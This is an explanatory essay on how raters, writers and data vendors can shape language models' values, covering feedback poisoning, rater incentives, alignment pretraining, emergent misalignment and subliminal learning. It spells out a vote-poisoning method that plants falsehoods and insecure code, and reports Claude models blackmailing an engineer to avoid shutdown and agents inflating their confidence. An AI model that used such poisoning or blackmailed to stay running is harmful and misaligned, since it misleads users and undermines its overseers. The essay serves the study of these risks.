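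Sun and colleagues adapt a payment rule from auctions, under which each group pays for the harm it does to the others:

payment = others' benefit if the group were absent − others' benefit with the group present

The table applies the rule to the example of humor and caution, leaving out the penalty for changing the model. Without A, the developer would choose style X for B.

| A's report | Style chosen | A's benefit | A's payment | A's net benefit |
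|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | X | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claims to dislike caution | Y | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The researchers tested the rule on versions of Llama 2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. In a second test, the competing goals were the quality of summaries and their faithfulness. In both tests, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or reporting more extreme preferences than it had, but it then had to pay enough more that honest reporting was its best choice. To save computation, they chose among blends of models they had already trained instead of training a new one for each report.

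Calculating exact payments for n groups takes n extra training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Comparing the final model with saved versions from the same training run takes almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee but may make some payments negative, meaning the developer has to pay the group. Either way, the rule suits organizations that jointly commission a model better than paid raters or ordinary users, who are unlikely to agree to pay for giving their opinions.

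If a platform can later check which users were right, it can reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use the example of a navigation app whose users judge competing descriptions of traffic. Road sensors later show who was right, and the platform adjusts each user's weight accordingly. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy and that the average loss compared with relying on the most accurate user shrinks towards zero. Taking the median of users' judgments doesn't eliminate this loss, because it never gives the most accurate user full weight. The method doesn't extend to matters of taste, such as whether a joke is offensive, because no sensor can check those judgments.

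Peer prediction scores each person's report against other people's reports, so it doesn't require a known correct answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy under one such method when there are many participants whose prior beliefs are drawn from the same distribution. Organized groups of raters might not meet that condition.

### Changing a model by voting on its answers

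Users who vote on a chatbot's answers have less control than someone who writes training documents, because they can't choose what the chatbot writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. In one test, the false statement was that a "wag" is an African jungle animal, and the true one was that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. Once the developer trains the model on these votes, it may repeat the falsehood to all users.

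The coin flip matters because the attacker can only reward a statement that the model produces. If the model already made the statement every time, rewarding it would teach the model little. An even chance gives the votes a strong effect. Adding the question "What is a wag?" to the request made the model more likely to give the false answer in ordinary conversations.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 votes using KTO. One attacker supplied 200 of these votes, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback data set. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

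| Target | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer 5 percent of the time for the animal and 34 percent for the news. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed after the attack.

The open-ended results are a better guide to what users would see, and they are much less alarming for false facts. When 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers in only 16 percent of open-ended tests. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. The attack was also much weaker when the researchers trained with DPO, with rates of 11 percent in multiple-choice tests and 5 percent in open-ended ones. Hillel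 and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but these numbers suggest that the choice of method matters a lot.

Adding more honest votes may not protect a model much. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned votes about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions 73 percent of the time. As with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

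Damaging a reward model in general takes far more false ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal. However, the standard accuracy measure hardly changed, so developers may not notice the damage. Raters may also not notice when their own choices are altered. When Wu secretly swapped which of two texts they had chosen, they failed to detect 91 percent of the swaps.

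Nobody appears to have shown that this attack works on a commercial chatbot, and some developers already limit the role of votes for other reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, reports that users tend to upvote messages at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also often don't vote on clarifying questions, so a model trained to win votes would favor long answers over them. The developers therefore used votes only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, which also protects against strategic voting.

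Attacks on feedback can also fail partway. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) tested a system that learns by writing rules for itself from feedback. All four kinds of poisoned feedback led it to write a rule about the attacker's trigger, but only one preserved the attacker's exact output to the end.

### Paying raters to agree

Most paid raters probably care more about keeping their jobs than about changing a chatbot, so their incentives depend on how the platform judges their work. Suppose a platform pays $1 for each rating that matches a colleague's, and a rater dislikes an answer that 80 percent of the others will like. An honest rating earns $0.20 on average, while a false one earns $0.80. Raters then try to predict each other's ratings, and real disagreement disappears from the data.

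Interviews with Google's contract raters suggest that agreement between raters can also be forced. In a 2025 Guardian investigation, reproduced by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a rater said that in meetings meant to settle differences, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers." Google replied that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. This is one worker's account, but it fits a wider pattern described by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) in *The Consensus Trap*. They reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money.

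Managers sometimes ask for this openly. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes an Argentine company that told workers to think about "what the client might want". *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a performance score that included "goodwill", based partly on how compliant a worker was.

Paying raters for their influence would have the opposite effect. In the bluntness example, removing A changes the mean by 1.5, removing B by 0.5 and removing C by 2, so B, the moderate, would earn the least. A rater with no opinion would earn the most by reporting an extreme score. No rating platform appears to pay this way.

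Raters can also have a chatbot do their work. If several of them use the same chatbot, their ratings will tend to agree, so a platform that rewards agreement may pay them more than people who do the rating themselves. A spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, said some contractors had been caught using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. Another Futurism article cites leaked documents from Scale AI, a competitor, that describe a large amount of spam, including AI-generated text, in a program to train Google's models.

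It is unknown how many raters use language models to do their work, but there are estimates for written tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers used language models to write text, and a survey in which 34 percent admitted it. In the paper's own survey of 155 researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected such text said they had seen AI-written responses, and nine of the 155 had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

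Openly using AI raters would save money, but they can also respond to incentives. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents reported their confidence in their own answers, and a system selected the most confident. The agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than in a neutral condition. A scoring rule that penalized false confidence reduced the increase to 0.070.

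### Filtering, audits and written rules

One rater's misreport has little effect when many independent people rate the same question. If 1,000 people rate bluntness and one of them reports 10 instead of 9, the mean rises by only 0.001. On a specialized topic that only five raters see, the same lie moves the mean by 0.2. A person who controls many accounts can also have a larger effect by repeating the lie from each one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in accounts for Outlier, Scale AI's rating platform, so a verified account does not guarantee that the verified person is using it.

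Audits work well against carelessness. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends mixing in "gold" tasks with known answers, giving the same item to several people and checking random samples. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) added three attention checks to every 30 posts, blocked AI agents in the browser and flagged people who copied text, but acknowledges that no such protocol can completely prevent AI use. A strategic rater would pass the attention checks, answer the gold tasks correctly and lie only on tasks without known answers.

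Filtering out inconsistent raters may favor strategic ones, because someone who always votes for the same side is more consistent than an honest person who is unsure. Filtering also changes the values a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The remaining raters may have had clearer opinions, but they were not representative of the original group.

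Written rules reduce a rater's power more directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specific guidelines and labels for individual rules when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A rater asked whether an answer contains medical advice has less room to exaggerate than one asked which answer is better, and an auditor can check the label. Vague rules, such as a ban on disrespectful answers, still leave raters much of that room.

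Written rules also shift influence from the raters to whoever writes the rules. The Guardian reported that in April 2025, Google's raters received guidelines that allowed a model to repeat a user's hate speech without it counting as a safety violation, as long as the model had not generated it. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed. Raters have to apply such guidelines even if they disagree with them, so someone who wants to change the model's values would gain more by influencing the guidelines than by misreporting their preferences.

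## Texts written to shape a model's values

A model's values are the stable preferences and standards of conduct expressed in its behavior, such as whether it deceives people to get its way. Developers try to set these values in post-training, when a model learns from example conversations, ratings and automatic rewards. Experiments show that other text can also change a model's values, even when the text has no visible connection to them. But so far, everyone shown to have done this also controlled the training.

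### Writing for future models

Some writers already treat AI models as part of their audience. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people who don't publish are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in training sets. He thinks early text could have lasting effects because he expects models to generate much of their successors' training data. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* quotes him comparing writing to "voting on the future of the shoggoth", a nickname for an AI too alien to understand.

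In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen wants to teach and persuade models because so many people will ask them questions. He also recommends being nice to them in case they favor writers who praise them, though he admits this is conjecture. He hopes future models will be able to reconstruct how he thought. Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) describes how he began posting memories of his early childhood so that an AI could one day write his biography.

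Neither Gwern nor Cowen has much feedback on whether his writing has shaped models' values. Gwern reports that models can identify his anonymous comments, and that a mentor character called "Gwern" sometimes appears in their output. A caller told Cowen that he was better than the OpenAI model the caller had consulted earlier. This suggests that models have learned about the two men, but not that they have adopted their values. Testing that would require training a model without their writing.

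Other bloggers have more modest aims. kody-w (2026), in *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, gives ideas distinctive names, includes working code, and links related posts so that models learn them together. Goedecke also writes to get into training data, but only so that models will pass on his ideas. He thinks trying to shape their personalities this way is pointless.

Scott Alexander explains in *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten) why writing to shape a model's values might be pointless. If a model averages everything people have written about religion, one more essay barely changes the average. If a superintelligent model reasons for itself, it would soon get beyond anything the essay could teach it. An essay matters only if models fall somewhere between these extremes.

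A contributor can try to overcome the averaging problem with volume. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI. With help from a $5,000 grant, he used AI to write 5,000 novels about a helpful AI companion, which he announced in *Silicon Morality Plays*. These and a later collection total about a billion tokens, which is still less than 0.1 percent of the trillion-word training set he assumed.

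### Stories about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text changes how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added AI-written documents about AIs that behaved badly in one case and well in the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training data.

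The test described situations in which an AI could choose a good or a bad action. In one, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which tested whether the training carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

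| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AIs had a much larger effect than those about dangerous AIs, even on questions that didn't match the documents. Adding more stories about dangerous AI did little, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many.

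All four models then received the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad documents also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behavior that a model has learned to recognize. Under some other training schedules, bad documents caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

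Timing mattered more than volume. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of good documents only at the end of pretraining, the model chose badly 15.2 percent of the time after post-training. Spreading 11 times as much over all of pretraining lowered this only to 13.2 percent. Developers decide which documents come last in pretraining, so someone who publishes on the web can't use this method.

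Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, used no reinforcement learning and tested only choices between two written options. A model that picks the good option in such a test might still behave badly when it can act. The researchers also used some of Silverbook's stories in other experiments, so his stories reached a model because researchers chose them, not because a crawler found them.

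Anthropic has found similar effects in its own, more capable models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety post-training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs, probably including science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test scenario gave the AI a different name.

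Researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of Claude's values and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test, the benefit of the documents about Claude's values lasted through reinforcement learning.

Explanations helped more than examples of good behavior alone. Training on transcripts in which the model avoided the bad action lowered the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 percent, while transcripts that included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a similar result from another method, which worked when documents explained behavior as a consequence of a value. These results give essayists some reason to think that arguments can influence models, but the arguments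 in these experiments didn't have to compete with many opposing ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Data can also change a model's values even when it isn't about values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20 percent of answers to eight questions they selected afterward, but in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions they chose in advance.

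The effect did not appear when the insecure code was requested for teaching purposes, so what the model learned depended on the context as well as the code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for quality checks because subtle errors are harder to spot.

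Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The result also tended to appear late in fine-tuning. They avoided it by stopping earlier, and kept an average of 93 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. When they rewrote advice as code or code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. They reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona.

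### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this by telling a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and having it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named that animal as its favorite more often. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment from one model to another.

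The effect seemed to require that the teacher and student start from the same base model. The proposed explanation was that training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed in small models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, that a shared base model helps subliminal learning but isn't necessary for it. In the table, a transfer is clear if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of all the comparison models, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

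| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. Someone who inspected any single list would find nothing suspicious.

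Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one test, up to 50 percent of a student's answers mentioned wolves when the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as in training, compared with at most 20 percent when the instructions were different. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in a small model trained that way, so it isn't purely an artifact of LoRA.

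Bloggers can't easily use this channel, because their writing doesn't come from a biased teacher model. A vendor of AI-generated training data could, especially if the developer buying it is fine-tuning a publicly available model that the vendor can also use as the teacher. The developer would then have to test for more than the trait the vendor intended. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for one color also raised the student's preference for related colors.

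### Why checks and prices miss values

A topic filter that looks for text about AI or ethics would miss the insecure code and the lists of numbers. A similarity check compares wording or meaning, so it wouldn't connect 5,000 different stories that teach the same lesson. Quality checks can catch insecure code, but they would miss the lists of numbers, which contain no errors.

Paying for accuracy can even reward the wrong contributors. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good documents throughout training lowered the average score on standard benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent, though some of this may be chance. A developer who paid by accuracy would give these documents a negative value, even though they reduced bad choices from 34 to 9 percent. Suppose the developer also counts conduct:

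value = change in accuracy + w × reduction in bad choices = −4 + 25w

Here w is the number of accuracy points the developer would give up to reduce bad choices by one point. The documents have a positive value only if w is above 0.16. Better measurement cannot determine w, because w reflects how much the developer cares about conduct.

Contributors could also tailor their texts to the test used to measure a model's conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their blackmail test improved the score on that test without improving conduct on broader tests. A contributor paid according to the blackmail score would earn money without making the model better behaved.

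### Tracing values to training data

Attribution can find some of the data behind a change in values. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to 45 percent of test questions. They ranked the examples by influence, removed some and retrained the model.

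| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking is clearly informative, while removing the examples that a standard safety classifier considered most harmful made no significant difference. But removing a fifth of the data eliminated only a small part of the misalignment, because the remaining examples had much the same effect. Training on 5 percent of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. Each example's leave-one-out value could therefore be close to zero even though the examples together caused the misalignment. The rankings also worked best on the model that had produced them, so an auditor couldn't reliably use one model's scores to blame a supplier for another model's behavior.

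Standard influence functions can also give too much weight to syntax. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they favored examples syntactically similar to the unwanted output, while a method based on the model's internal concepts found examples closer in meaning.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary values. *Where do LLM values come from* measured 265 values in the open model OLMo at each stage of training, then tried to predict the changes from the post-training data. The predictions were usually better than chance, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Using only 1 percent of the data gave similar predictions, which suggests that the values were spread thinly across the data. A method that used only the text failed to predict the effect of buggy code, while one that used the model's internal activity had moderate success.

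The same study shows that a document's effect depends on the model trained on it. One data set paired safer answers with less safe ones to teach a model to prefer the safer ones. It made OLMo less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than OLMo's own. The researchers also point out that every behavior has a most influential training example, so finding that example doesn't explain why the model didn't follow the examples that taught the opposite.

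### Can contributors outweigh post-training?

Paid or coordinated contributors might try to tilt a model's values by, for example, publishing thousands of stories in which AIs defer to a particular government. Alexander replies that developers' own training will outweigh such texts. He expects companies to enforce neutrality on sensitive subjects such as religion, regardless of what people write about them online. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in Anthropic's training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

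Some of the experiments support this. Post-training largely removed the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted with web comments, and the documents about bad AIs didn't make the post-trained model worse than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues also used five times as many tokens as Silverbook has produced, in a far smaller training set than commercial developers use. Tice and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would need the same amount of text or the same share of its training set.

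But post-training dominates only in the situations it covers. The blackmail occurred in a situation it didn't cover, and the effects of the good documents persisted after post-training. Training meant to correct a problem can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It reports that GPT-4o passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers to two of eight questions when its instructions resembled those in the coding data.

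The reply is mostly convincing for people who publish on the open web. It is less convincing for vendors who supply post-training data, because it assumes that the developer controls what the model learns from that data. Five percent of the bad career advice was only 295 examples. The model trained on nothing else, so a vendor would probably need more data in a commercial mixture, but far less than the billions of tokens that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining. Raters who misreport their preferences also do so during post-training.

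### Contribution, advocacy and covert manipulation

A text isn't manipulative just because its author wants to influence a model. A blogger who explains their beliefs under a stable name contributes in the same way as any other author, even if they hope models will read their posts. kody-w argues that if people like him stopped writing, models would learn from whoever remained, including large technology companies and content farms.

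Silverbook's project is advocacy. He wants to change how models behave, and he published his aim, his method and the stories, so developers can decide whether to use them. Covert manipulation depends on hiding something developers would want to know, such as who paid for a text, how many people hold the view it expresses, or what the data will teach a model. A useful test is whether the attempt would still work if the developer knew all of this. Tice and colleagues used Silverbook's stories knowing what they were, but a developer would reject a vendor's numbers if it knew they came from a biased teacher model.

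A paid text isn't covert if readers can see who paid for it. Publishing in large volume is harder to judge. If Silverbook had published his 5,000 novels under 5,000 invented names, the content would be the same, but the names would falsely suggest that thousands of people had chosen to write about kind AIs. Cowen openly advises writers to flatter models, but flattery appeals to a possible bias instead of giving a reason to agree.

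Developers can't make these distinctions from the text alone. They need to know its provenance, including the author, the sponsor and any model that generated it. A label on a website helps only if the training pipeline keeps it.

Alexander's further objection applies even to open advocacy. He thinks an AI needs basic principles such as freedom and fairness, but he doubts that writers should use AI to impose their views about how other people should live. When someone with contacts at major AI companies asked him to suggest books for teaching models ethics, he couldn't name one. Developers face the same problem and have far more power over the result. Anthropic has at least published the values it wants Claude to have, so outsiders can criticize them.
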